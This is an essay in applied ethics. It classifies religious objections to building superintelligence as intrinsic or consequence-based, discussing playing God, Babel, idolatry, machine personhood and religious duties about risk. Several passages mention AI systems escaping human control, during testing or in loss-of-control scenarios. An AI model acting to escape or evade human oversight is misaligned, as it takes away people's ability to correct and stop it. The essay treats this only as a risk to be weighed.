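# Intrinsic and consequence-based religious objections to superintelligence

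## Superintelligence and the two kinds of religious objection

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) gives this definition in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has gathered signatures for a ban on such systems until scientists agree that they are safe and the public wants them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it excels at only one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) also falls short of the definition, because the term usually means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Researchers have agreed on no threshold for either, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, and the uneven abilities of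 current systems make one hard to set. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the channel in 2026 that AI was already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still fell short in common sense.

Leading developers are working towards superintelligence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people but call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. Altman expects early forms of superintelligence within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now gives a date of 2028 or 2029, but only for AGI, in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

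Some religious people think that nobody should build superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader whom Hardin quotes, calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". This could mean that creating them is immoral because they are dangerous, in which case Moore would have no objection to a machine that was demonstrably safe. It could also mean that creating them is immoral apart from the danger, in which case he would object even to a safe one.

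### Comstock's distinction

Bioethicists faced the same ambiguity a generation ago in the debate over genetically modified (GM) crops. In his 2001 essay *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock complained that people on all sides were conflating two kinds of objection, which he called extrinsic and intrinsic.

An extrinsic, or consequence-based, objection condemns a technology for its expected results, such as irreversible damage to soils and waters from GM crops. An intrinsic objection condemns the process itself, whatever its results. Comstock's main example is the claim that it is unnatural to engineer plants, animals and foods at all. He had counted fourteen versions of that claim and reduced them to four, one of which is the charge of playing God. The distinction has since become standard in applied ethics. A textbook that reprints Comstock's essay refers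 readers to sections headed "Extrinsic Concerns" and "Intrinsic Concerns".

Comstock argued that consequence-based objections give a country good reason to set up testing and regulators, but cannot by themselves justify even a moratorium. The harms might turn out to be small and the benefits larger, and nobody can find out without doing the research and the field trials. He thought a sound intrinsic objection would justify a permanent ban, and a country that accepted it would have to give up the benefits too.

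In 1988 Comstock published one of the first philosophical attacks on agricultural biotechnology, and he went on to oppose all of it. He had reversed his position by the time he addressed New Zealand's inquiry into genetic modification. Comstock (2000), in *A Brief for The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification of New Zealand*, says he changed his mind largely because he no longer thought anyone could sustain the intrinsic objections. He describes himself as a practising evangelical and the chair of his local church council.

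Comstock tested objections by asking whether objectors would apply their principle uniformly, and whether it led to conclusions that hardly anyone could accept. One complaint was that biotechnology gives humans a power they have never had before. Comstock replied that if novelty made an act wrong, then the first doctor to give a new anaesthetic did wrong, and so did the first farmers, who took on an enormous new power when they gave up hunting and gathering. He treated the complaint that biotechnology turns life into a commodity in the same way, since people have bought and sold ordinary wheat and pigs for centuries.

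This method shows that an objector who eats ordinary bacon but condemns GM pork is inconsistent. Comstock needs more than that, because the objector could become consistent by condemning ordinary bacon too. He partly admits this when he grants that the complaint about commodities may be true, but he sets it aside because our institutions have long accepted the practice. Elsewhere in the essay, he warns that a whole society can agree on something unjust, such as not letting women own property. A religious critic could fairly ask why long acceptance should count for more in one case than in the other.

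Comstock does believe, though, that some acts are wrong despite their good results. He rejects the principle that one should always improve the welfare of the most people, because it would require a surgeon to kill one healthy person and share out the organs among six patients. But he denies that genetic engineering is wrong in this way.

The distinction applies to superintelligence with little adjustment. A person who objects because they expect such a system to escape human control and kill people, or to destroy livelihoods or civil liberties, has a consequence-based objection. A person who thinks that making a mind greater than our own means taking over a role that belongs to God has an intrinsic objection, because it would stand even if the mind did nothing but cure diseases. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would still object to a system that harmed nobody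 and did what people asked.

The test is useful because the same words can express either kind of objection. Hardin lists the "erosion of dignity" among feared results, alongside economic displacement and risks to national security. A theologian could use the same phrase to mean that making such a machine is itself an affront to human dignity, even before anyone switches it on.

Comstock qualifies his own talk of a permanent ban when he considers whether a government may act on a religious objection. He argues that in a society of many faiths, nobody should get a technology banned for purely sectarian reasons, because the ban would override the consciences of people who believe just as sincerely that God permits the technology. He would ask any religious objector on what authority they speak for their tradition and whether others within it disagree. None of this bears on whether the objection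 is true, because an act can be gravely wrong even if the state should not forbid it.

### Wrongs with exceptions and wrongs without

Most people think that lying is wrong in itself. A lie that nobody discovers and that harms nobody still wrongs the person who believed it. But most of these people would lie to a murderer who came to the door and asked where his victim was hiding. They treat lying as a defeasible wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Augustine taught that every lie is a sin, and Immanuel Kant argued that one must not lie even to the murderer. For them the rule against lying is an exceptionless norm, which no benefit or circumstance can override.

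Everyone in this dispute has an intrinsic objection to lying, but they disagree about what could outweigh it. So "wrong in itself" does not mean "wrong whatever the consequences", and Comstock was too quick to infer a permanent ban from a sound intrinsic objection. The ban follows if the objection has no exceptions, but if it can be outweighed, someone still has to weigh it against the hunger that the crops might relieve.

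His central case, unnaturalness, looks defeasible. The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley (2003) says in *The Myths We Live By* that people who call contraception or farming unnatural are raising a real objection, one that others can understand, spell out and weigh against other considerations. She thinks such arguments often end in agreement, given time and good will. An exceptionless norm could not be weighed in this way, because no other consideration could count against it.

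Anyone who says that building superintelligence is wrong in itself faces the same choice. On the exceptionless reading, people must not build it even to end a plague or to forestall a worse system that someone else is about to finish. On the defeasible reading, either might be reason enough. The two readings can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a defeasible objection may be so weighty that nothing likely to happen would outweigh it. People who hold different readings might campaign together for decades before a case divided them.

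### Ground, duration and evidence

People who argue about superintelligence often conflate three questions. The first is whether building it is wrong because of the kind of act it is or because of what it causes or risks. The second is whether humanity should renounce it permanently ("never") or refrain from building it until stated conditions are met ("not yet"). The third is what evidence, if any, would lead the objector to withdraw the objection. The obvious candidate is safety evidence, meaning evidence that a system will not cause catastrophe and will stay under human control.

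Whether a religious objection to superintelligence is intrinsic or consequence-based does not settle how long it holds or what would answer it. Many intrinsic objectors do rule out superintelligence permanently and disregard safety evidence, while many consequence-based objectors oppose it for now and wait for test results. Comstock's two practical conclusions suggest this pattern. But finding out how long an objection holds and what would answer it requires examining particular arguments and how religious communities have behaved. There are already two difficulties with relying on the ground of the objection alone.

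Comstock's case against a moratorium assumes that researchers can learn how dangerous a technology is without bringing the danger about. That is a fair assumption for many crops, which a scientist can grow on a small plot and dig up again. But people who fear superintelligence tend to fear the test itself, because if a system escaped control during testing, people might not be able to end the test. If they are right, a consequence-based objection can support a moratorium, perhaps a very long one.

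The other difficulty is that people's wording can mislead. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman have written that OpenAI would prefer never to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control over the future. Despite the word "never", this is a fairly relaxed "not yet", because Altman says in the same report that the limits he proposes could loosen as confidence in safety measures increases. A bishop who used the same sentence might mean something much stricter, and only further questions would reveal that.

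### Midgley's criticism

Everything so far depends on being able to judge an act separately from its consequences, which Midgley doubted we can do. She argued this first in an article, *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), and then in the book. She writes that ethicists like to divide objections to biotechnology into those about dangerous consequences and those about the act itself, and that this division can "split the subject disastrously" unless somebody brings the two together again.

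Her reason is that neither kind of objection works well alone. The probable consequences of a new technology are usually too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Intrinsic objections made without reference to consequences look like mere emotion, and people dismiss them as "the yuk factor". She adds that objectors often use religious language, which many people now assume outsiders cannot understand, so their objections seem closed to discussion. She therefore made her own argument in secular terms.

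Midgley argues that the division hides the fact that some bad consequences are not accidental but a sign of what was wrong with the act itself. Habitual lying destroys trust, but not in the way a tornado kills people. A lie already expresses disrespect, and someone who lies habitually has accepted the loss of trust as part of what they are doing. Midgley says that those who set up slavery likewise "get what they are asking for", since it invites resentment, bitterness and corruption.

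This is a problem for the rough test of imagining the act without its harms. Slavery without resentment, fear or corruption is hard to picture, and if someone did picture it, we might wonder whether it was still slavery. What an act is depends partly on its normal results, so when we imagine it without them, we may be judging a different act.

Midgley's argument is much stronger for lying and slavery than for her farming example, mad cow disease. To save money, British producers put sheep's brains and other animal waste into cattle feed. The cattle fell ill, and so did people who ate the beef. Many in Britain said that the country had asked for it. Midgley takes them to mean that ignoring what kind of animal a cow is is wrong in itself, and that nobody who does so should be surprised when the cow's health suffers. She is explaining this thought and has not yet defended it. But nobody could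 have predicted that particular disease from a description of the feed, and the insult to the cow would have been the same if the sheep's brains had been harmless. It is also very easy to say after a disaster that someone was asking for it.

Comstock, who had read the article, gave a shorter answer. He accepted Midgley's point that attention to feelings can start people reasoning and change how they see the world. But he wrote that the feelings behind his own opposition to GM crops "did not survive the stirring up of reasoning".

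Whether an objection to losing control of superintelligence is intrinsic or consequence-based depends largely on whether the loss comes with building it, as mistrust comes with lying, or is a risk of building it, like the disease that came with the feed. The actor Stephen Fry, whom Hardin quotes, holds that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. This does not follow from the definition, because a system could outperform every human at most tasks and still take instructions from them. Fry also needs the premise that people cannot control what they do not understand. Altman and Brockman accept a weaker version of that premise. They write that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers meant it to want, may be beyond human control if it is far enough beyond human understanding. If they are right that control only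 may be lost, the objection is to taking a risk and is consequence-based. If Fry is right, building superintelligence means giving up control, and an objection that sounds like a prediction is an objection to the act itself. An objector persuaded by Midgley would want to know how closely the loss of control follows from building the system before classifying the objection.

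## The case that building superintelligence is wrong in itself

Some religious critics would object even to a superintelligence that harmed nobody and always did what people asked. They might say that its builders had usurped God's place as creator, repeated the pride of Babel, made an idol, supplanted human beings, or manufactured a person to be used.

Some religious critics condemn the act of building superintelligence, some condemn the builders' motive, and others worry about how users will respond to the machine. If the act itself is wrong, the only remedy is not to build it. But builders can reform a bad motive and users can refuse to worship a machine, and critics who raised only those objections may then accept building it.

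### Playing God

People accused scientists of playing God long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the "Playing God" Card*, gives the general form of the argument: we should not play God, using a certain technology amounts to playing God, and so we should not use it. For superintelligence, a religious critic might fill it in like this:

1. Only God may create minds.
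2. To build a superintelligence is to create a mind.
3. Therefore human beings may not build one.

Here the wrong lies in the act. It makes no difference how kind the builders are or what anyone does with the machine afterwards.

Kirkham (2006), in *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'*, gives a reason to doubt that talk of playing God is just fear expressed in religious terms. She cites a British survey on new food technologies in which 70 per cent of people thought genetic engineering morally wrong and only 27 per cent thought it frightening, so at least four in ten thought it wrong without finding it frightening.

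Kirkham discusses the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick, who takes these objectors to mean that biotechnologists are trying to rival God's power to create life. Chadwick notes the obvious replies that people create life whenever they have children, and that engineers only rearrange existing materials, whereas God created the world from nothing.

Both replies carry over to AI. Developers work with silicon, electricity and human writing, none of which they made from nothing. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that people who build thinking machines would not be usurping God's power of creating souls any more than parents do, since both would only be providing "mansions for the souls".

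Turing's reply is awkward for anyone who believes that a mind needs a soul and that only God can give one, because on that view engineers can't take over God's role. They would have built either a machine that houses a mind God created or a machine with no mind.

An objector could fall back on the claim that even helping to create a mind goes beyond what God allows. Chadwick asks where that boundary lies and doubts that anyone could find out, even if everyone agreed that God exists and that God's will is sacred. A believer who can consult scripture and a church need not share that doubt. Kirkham's own point is harder to answer. Hardly anyone now has moral qualms about grafted fruit trees or hybrid plants, and she suspects that much of what people call unnatural may just be unfamiliar. But grafting does not produce anything that thinks, so someone could accept every past invention and still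 object to creating minds.

The best reply is theological. If God invites people to help with creation, they do not trespass merely by making something new. Pope Leo XIV, in his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), treats human invention as a way of sharing in God's work of creation. In a document quoted in Aleteia's *Vatican offices release note on AI* (2025), two Vatican departments similarly say that people who advance science and technology are helping God to perfect the world he made.

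This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that invention itself usurps God's place. It does not show that every invention is welcome, because a person can collaborate in a piece of work without having permission to do all of it. The two departments plainly think there are limits, since the same document, *Antiqua et Nova* (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2025), repeats Pope Francis's call to prohibit the use of weapons that pick out and strike targets by themselves. So the objector can accept that people share in God's creating and still hold that minds are an exception. But they must give a reason for the exception, and "only God may create minds" merely restates it.

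Mizrahi thinks that people who talk of playing God mean more than trespassing on God's territory. God is by definition all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and in his view people play God when they use a technology as if they were too. He proposes three tests: whether the technology could escape human control, whether it could have unforeseen consequences, and whether people could misuse it.

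Superintelligence fails all three tests, but so does fire. The word "could" sets a very low bar, so most useful inventions would count as playing God unless we also asked how likely and how bad the trouble would be. Mizrahi denies that his version is an argument from consequences, because it rests on the concept of God. But if engineers showed that they could control a system, they would no longer be claiming a power they lacked. Safety evidence would therefore answer at least his question about control, though it would be irrelevant to someone who thinks that only God may make minds.

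Kirkham, by contrast, argues that people who speak of playing God often sound as if they are describing a forbidden act when they are really doubting the virtue and intentions of the person who does it. She thinks that on this reading we may not need to find exactly where God or nature set a limit, because the virtues can guide us without one. If critics of AI mean the same thing, their complaint is about the virtue and intentions of the people building it.

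### The tower of Babel

In the book of Genesis, people who all speak one language settle on a plain and start to build a city, with a tower that will reach heaven. They want to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language so that they can no longer understand one another, scatters them over the earth, and the building stops. Pope Leo recalls the story near the beginning of *Magnifica Humanitas* as a warning about pride. Applied to superintelligence, the warning becomes an argument:

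1. It is wrong to try to reach heaven by our own power and for our own glory.
2. The people building superintelligence are trying to do this.
3. Therefore what they are doing is wrong.

The second premise is a claim about particular people's motives, and there is some evidence for it. In Compact, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute complains that the people steering AI development claim their "machines of loving grace" can save humanity. Christians expect God to do that.

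But people work on AI for many reasons. Some want to cure diseases and some want to get rich, and neither of these is the sin of Babel, though greed is a sin of its own. Others are afraid of what will happen if a rival builds superintelligence first. They resemble the builders in Genesis, who feared that without the city they would be scattered over the earth.

The obvious reply is that the Babel story condemns the builders' pride, not building itself. Cathedral builders also raised towers towards heaven. A team that built superintelligence humbly, to relieve suffering and not for glory, would not repeat that sin, even if it used the same techniques as a proud team. On this reading, a critic should want the builders to repent, and would have no further complaint on this score if they did. Evidence that the system is safe would not answer this complaint, which is about pride and not about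 whether the tower might fall.

A defender of the argument could answer that some projects, such as declaring oneself emperor of the world, can't be undertaken without pride. If building superintelligence were like that, pride would be as closely tied to it as mistrust is to lying in Midgley's account, and the act itself would be wrong after all. But building superintelligence seems unlikely to require pride. A laboratory that wanted better drugs might build more and more capable systems until one of them outperformed everybody at most things, even if nobody there wished to rival God. And a pope who praises invention as a share in God's work can hardly treat all great ambition as pride.

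A critic who will accept superintelligence only from repentant, humble builders may in practice never accept it, because most Christians believe that nobody's motives become wholly pure in this life. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, the theologian Ted Peters (2025) quotes the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, who compares AI to a golem or a genie because it will do what we ask. Green finds the sin in the people who ask, and adds that we seem unable to deny ourselves the means to act on our bad desires on an ever larger scale.

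### Making an idol

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith worries about what people will do with advanced AI once they have it. It observes that as society drifts away from religion, some people turn to AI for a meaning and fulfilment that only God can give. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To put something of our own making in God's place is idolatry.
2. People who look to a superintelligence for meaning and direction, as to a being greater than themselves, put it in God's place.
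3. Therefore they commit idolatry.

The dicastery thinks AI may be more seductive than ancient idols. The Psalms mock those idols for having mouths but not speaking, whereas AI speaks, or at least seems to. The dicastery adds that people who worshipped AI would be worshipping humanity, since AI is a "pale reflection" of the people who made it, and that they would become slaves to their own work. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, returned to the theme in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). According to Mares's *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (2026), the commission fears that people who trust machines totally will exchange the "living God" for a "virtual God".

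As it stands, the conclusion applies to users. It applies to builders only if it is also wrong to make something that other people will worship, and the Bible does not support that as a general rule. In the book of Numbers, Moses makes a bronze serpent on God's instructions, and Israelites who look at it recover from snakebite. Centuries later their descendants are burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah breaks it in pieces, but nobody blames Moses for having made it. Aaron does do wrong when he makes the golden calf, but he makes it because the people have asked him for a god.

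A builder can reply that users are free not to worship the system. A parish could have a superintelligence do its accounts without anyone worshipping it. A company that advertised its system as a guide to the meaning of life would be closer to Aaron, who made the golden calf, than to Moses, who destroyed it, but the company could change its advertising and keep the system.

Christopher Reilly, whom Peters quotes and who wrote a book on AI and sin, warns that people may struggle to stop treating chatbots as persons, or even as something divine. If most users could not stop, builders would have a strong reason to hold back, but that reason would rest on a prediction about how users behave. Although idolatry is wrong in itself for the person who commits it, this objection to building is consequence-based, because other people's idolatry is a foreseeable result of releasing the machine. Evidence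 about how people behave around such machines would bear on the objection more directly than safety evidence would. Control still matters in one respect, because people who control a machine can destroy it if it becomes an idol, as Hezekiah smashed the bronze serpent.

### Replacing the human being

Pope Leo writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that the human being "must never be replaced or surpassed". An opponent of superintelligence could build an argument on this sentence:

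1. God made human beings in his image and gave them a place in creation that nothing else may take.
2. A superintelligence would replace or surpass them.
3. Therefore nobody should build one.

The image of God is the biblical teaching that human beings have a unique likeness to God and a role given by God.

Leo's own target is the narrower one of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to lift human beings above their biological limits. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists, who expect such changes to go so far that the results may no longer count as human. It faults both for treating the body as an obstacle when it is part of who a person is. A researcher who builds a superintelligence to design drugs may not want to leave the body behind or change human nature, so it would take further argument to show that Leo's sentence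 applies to that researcher.

Jones wants the pope to declare the transhumanist vision evil, and he says the people steering AI development hope to save humanity by "usurping it". An Orthodox writer for The Cannon Online reads a long series of Catholic documents as teaching that all efforts to supersede, overcome or replace man are "both doomed and intrinsically evil". In Catholic moral theology, no purpose can justify an intrinsically evil act.

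Whether this is right depends on what it means to surpass human beings. A superintelligence would, by definition, surpass us in ability. But cranes are stronger than we are and chess programs beat our best players, and no church objects to either. A superintelligence would be better than us at far more things. That would be humbling, but it is not obvious why the larger number would make building it wrong.

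Surpassing human beings in worth would be much more serious, but the objectors' own doctrine gives the best reply. The Cannon Online's writer begins with a letter of 1 BC in which an Egyptian called Hilarion tells his pregnant wife to keep the baby if it is a boy and cast it out if it is a girl. The writer takes Hilarion to have measured a child's worth by its usefulness, and he praises the Church for rejecting that measure. If he is right to reject it, a machine that is more useful than any person does not reduce anyone's worth. Building such a machine would then not surpass human beings in worth, which is the respect that matters most to the objector, and so could not be wrong for that reason.

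That leaves the role God gave human beings, which includes looking after the earth and making moral decisions. People could lose this role without losing their worth, just as a king who lets his ministers govern is still king but no longer rules. The dicastery says that humanity is already "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. In a passage Jones quotes, the theological commission warns that general AI could escape human control if people consciously weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence.

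This is the most persuasive version of the argument, but the wrong it identifies lies mainly in handing over human judgement. A government could consult a superintelligence and still decide for itself. Someone who builds a system to replace human judgement shares the blame because that is their purpose, but someone who builds an adviser shares it only if building one leads people to give up deciding almost as surely as habitual lying leads to mistrust. The dicastery seems to think people can resist this, since it asks them to use AI to complement human intelligence, not replace it.

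Some religious thinkers do not share the first premise. Peters describes a Buddhist line of thought, taken from the scholar Primož Krašovec, that the self is the source of craving and craving distorts reasoning. On this view, a machine that reasoned without a self would be something to aspire to. Krašovec holds that AI reaches its full potential when it stops imitating human intelligence and overcomes it.

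### A person made for use

So far the critics have been defending God or human beings. It is also possible to object on behalf of the machine:

1. Nobody may make a person as a product for others to use.
2. If a superintelligence were a person, its builders would have made it as a product for others to use.
3. Therefore nobody may build a superintelligence that would be a person.

The contrast behind the first premise appears in the Nicene Creed, which describes Christ as "begotten, not made", meaning that he shares his Father's nature and was not created. A human parent likewise begets someone of the same standing, whereas a maker has authority over the thing made. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Respect for Human Life* (1987), usually called *Donum Vitae*, applies a similar contrast to children. It says that nobody may desire or conceive a child as the product of medical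 or biological techniques, because that would reduce the child to an object of technology, and that nobody can own a child or have a right to one.

The congregation therefore rejects in vitro fertilisation between spouses, even when no embryo dies and the intentions are good. It does so partly because the procedure places the child's life and identity in the power of doctors and biologists. It calls this domination, a relationship in which one party is subject to a power it cannot check or revoke, and holds that domination is contrary to the equality that parents and children should share.

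If a superintelligence were a person, it would be in a far worse position than a child conceived at a fertility clinic. A company would design it to a specification, own it, sell its labour and switch it off when a better model became available. Parents who use a fertility clinic do none of these things and raise the child themselves.

Proof that the system will stay under human control would reassure someone who fears catastrophe. But it would strengthen this argument, because if the system is a person, the proof would show that its makers have produced a perfectly obedient slave.

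The congregation's teaching also weakens Turing's comparison between building a machine and having a child. The congregation holds that every child, however conceived, is a "living gift of the divine Goodness", but it still considers the technique wrong. By the same reasoning, God might give a soul to a machine that engineers should not have built.

One of two good replies is that the comparison with children holds only in part. The congregation's case rests heavily on the belief that a child should come into the world as the fruit of its parents' love in marriage. There is no equivalent right way to make a machine, so an engineer cannot be bypassing it. The objector has to rely on the argument about domination and explain why it is enough without the argument about marriage.

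The other reply is that people could make a person without meaning to use it, and could set it free. The Orthodox theologian Marius Dorobantu, whom Peters quotes, finds nothing in Christian theology that rules out AI one day becoming a person and sharing in the image of God. He calls this "a big if", but says that if it happened, Christians would have every reason to rejoice at having new neighbours to love.

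The wrong here lies in the act, provided that we describe the act fully as building a person to serve. At Babel the wrong lay in the motive, and a proud builder and a humble one could produce identical machines. But developers build obedience into the system by training it to do what people ask. To make a free person, they would have to build a different machine, and people who fear catastrophe would not want a free superintelligence at all.

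Peters sees the same difficulty but draws a different lesson. He writes that if humanity creates a new intelligent species and then forces it to obey, we may find ourselves to be "slavers". But he is also uneasy about preventing superintelligence. If governments block it to protect human safety and dignity, we may never learn whether a machine could have selfhood, and he asks whether we can live with not knowing. By selfhood he means a centred consciousness that sets its own goals and acts on them.

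We already leave many questions unanswered because finding the answers would require doing something wrong. Herodotus tells of an Egyptian king who ordered a shepherd to raise two babies without letting them hear a word, to find out which language they would speak. The question is interesting, but nobody now thinks we should repeat the experiment. If the only way to learn whether a machine can be a person is to make one and keep it in service, we should not do that either.

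We might gain this knowledge even if superintelligence were banned. Peters lists seven marks of intelligence, including interiority and self-reflection, and says that most mammals show all seven. If a dog can have a self, a self does not require superhuman ability, and researchers could look for one in much less capable machines. They would still have to worry about how they treated any self they found. His concern is a stronger argument against banning all research into machine selfhood than against banning superintelligence.

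### If machines cannot understand

Pope Leo holds that machines cannot truly understand anything. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith says that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional", meaning it would perform the functions of a mind without having one. Andrea Tornielli (2025) writes in *AI*, an article explaining the dicastery's view in the Vatican's newspaper, that AI performs tasks but cannot think. Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian quoted by Peters, considers it a category error to treat AI as a person.

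If they are right that no machine will ever have a mind, two of the arguments may not apply, because engineers would be neither usurping God's power to create minds nor enslaving a person. Superintelligence could still be possible, since the definition requires only that a system outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Chess programs already outperform people at one such task without, as far as anyone can tell, understanding anything. So a believer could be certain that there will never be a machine mind and still expect to see a superintelligence.

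The other arguments do not depend on the machine understanding anything. The biblical writers find idol worship absurd because an idol is usually lifeless. The dicastery quotes the Book of Wisdom, where the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he at least has life. The builders at Babel were guilty of pride although they never reached heaven. A machine can also take over a judge's work without understanding justice, and many people would think that worse than losing the work to a machine that did understand it. The theological commission, as Jones quotes it, describes AGI as able to replace the "computational and operational aspects" of human intelligence, and it finds that ability alone worrying.

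The Sikh writer Hardev Singh Virk holds both views. Peters quotes him as saying that consciousness is a unique gift of God to human beings. Virk also says that Sikh scripture does not sanction machines that "act as superhumans", and that machines controlling human behaviour would be disastrous. He objects to how such machines would act and what would follow, so his objection applies even if they are not conscious.

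A defender of the playing-God argument could say that trying to create a mind is wrong even if the attempt is bound to fail. A man who fires into an empty bed, believing his enemy is asleep in it, has done something very wrong. Perhaps someone who sets out to create a mind has likewise tried to take God's place. But this makes the wrong depend on what the builders believe they are doing, rather than on what they do. It also has the strange result that an engineer whom Pope Leo had convinced that machines cannot understand could keep building with a clear conscience, because that engineer would not be trying to create a mind.

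A better defence starts from uncertainty. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes should not shoot until he is sure that it is not a person. People who are unsure whether a superintelligence would be a person have a similar reason not to build one for use. This reason would no longer apply if they became sure that it would not be a person, but that could take a very long time, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has a mind.

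The Vatican's confidence is unlikely to convince everyone. The Cannon Online agrees that machines can never share human nature, but warns that the Vatican's technical argument that AI is only an unconscious device for finding statistical associations may become outdated. It points out that the theological commission itself accepts that people increasingly grow AI systems rather than consciously design them. It expects that some AI will eventually make a plausible claim to be conscious.

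A more strictly religious case for impossibility does not depend on how the machines work. Turing considered, and quickly dismissed, the theological objection that thought belongs to the immortal soul and that God has given no soul to machines. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, argues that the objection is "not the pushover" that Turing took it to be. But even if it is sound, it is a reason to think that machine minds will never exist, not that building a superintelligence is wrong.

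The Cannon Online favours a different defence of human uniqueness. Christians have always believed in intelligent beings other than humans, namely angels and demons, and the article finds it striking that none of the Vatican documents mentions them. A Church that drew on this tradition could admit that a machine was intelligent and still deny that it was made in the image of God. There would then again be machine minds for the Church to forbid, but it would have to stop saying that machines cannot understand.

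## The case from the risk of catastrophe, and the evidence that would answer it

A believer can think there is nothing wrong with making a mind and still oppose superintelligence because it might kill everyone. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) reports that a group of American evangelical leaders made this kind of objection in a letter to President Trump in May 2025. They wanted the country to develop AI that cures diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their wording suggests that they would have to reconsider if somebody found a way to control such machines.

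They fear what is usually called loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others find such scenarios implausible because they think AI will never be capable enough or that the people monitoring it would notice and stop it.

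### Religious duties not to endanger life

People of any religion or none can object to being killed by a superintelligence, but several religious traditions have rules about danger that go further than simply weighing good results against bad ones.

Jews, Christians and Muslims have generally taught that human life is sacred because it comes from God, and that people may not dispose of it as they like. Many say something similar about the earth. According to the Psalms, "the earth is the Lord's", and in Genesis God puts Adam in the garden to till it and keep it. Believers call this role stewardship. A trustee who bets a family's savings at a casino does wrong even if he wins, because the money was not his to bet. If humanity holds the world in trust, people who gamble with it do wrong in the same way.

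Stewardship cannot forbid every risk, though. In a parable in Matthew's gospel, a master praises the servants who traded with his money and punishes the one who was afraid and buried it. The master evidently knew that traders sometimes lose everything. But these servants risked only his money, and he would have survived its loss.

Jewish law includes a duty to preserve life, *pikuach nefesh*, which overrides almost every other commandment. The rabbis applied it even when they weren't sure a life was at stake. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, requires people to dig through the rubble even when they don't know whether anyone is underneath or still alive. Deuteronomy similarly requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet round the roof, because somebody might fall off.

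But a developer can appeal to the same duty. If a superintelligence would find a cure for cancer, more people die with every year of delay. Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague in the eighteenth century, faced a similar question when he was asked whether doctors in London might dissect a man who had died after an operation for a bladder stone, so that they could treat later patients better. He replied that saving life could justify the dissection only if there was a patient at hand whom it might help. A rabbi who followed him might say that hypothetical cures for future patients do not excuse endangering the public now. The developer could answer, correctly, that many cancer patients are already at hand, but nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence would help them.

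In a hadith, the Prophet Muhammad says that there should be no harming and no returning of harm. Jurists built several maxims on this saying, including that averting harm takes priority over gaining benefits. A Muslim who applied this maxim to superintelligence would want more than a forecast that the benefits would slightly exceed the harms. But another maxim is to choose the lesser of two evils. A Muslim engineer who believed that somebody else was about to finish a much more dangerous system could use that maxim to defend building a safer one first.

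Some believers do not worry about extinction, because they trust that God would never let it happen. The biblical ban on putting God to the test is aimed at this reasoning. In the gospels, the devil takes Jesus to the top of the temple and invites him to jump, quoting a psalm in which God promises to send angels to catch him. Jesus refuses, and quotes Deuteronomy: "You shall not put the Lord your God to the test." His point is that he may not create the danger and leave God to deal with it, even though God could save him. This is a good answer to a believer who would build superintelligence and rely on providence, but it does not apply to an engineer who relies on engineering to make it safe.

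### How small the risk would have to be

None of these duties comes with a number attached, and it helps to see what a number would look like. Suppose that building superintelligence brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is p. We measure both B and L against not building it. The expected value of building is then

(1 − p)B − pL,

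which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). If the loss is as large as the benefit, a risk of just under one half is acceptable. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, p must be below one in a thousand, or 0.1%.

People with different moral views would put different figures into this formula. Someone who followed the Islamic maxim about averting harm might count every harm double, which would lower the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Evidence could still meet this stricter threshold.

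If the loss is infinite, however, the expected value of building is infinitely bad for any p above zero. No test will ever show that p is exactly zero, so an ordinary worry about consequences becomes a permanent objection. Some religious people do speak of loss in this way. According to the Mishnah, anyone who destroys one life is treated as if they had destroyed a whole world, and some rabbis have concluded that every life has infinite value. A Christian might say that extinction would cut short God's purposes for humanity, and that nothing finite could make up for that.

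But if every life has infinite value, the argument from infinite loss also forbids building a bridge or driving an ambulance, since either might kill someone. The benefits of a superintelligence become infinite too, because it might save a life, and the formula gives no answer when the benefit B and the loss L are both infinite.

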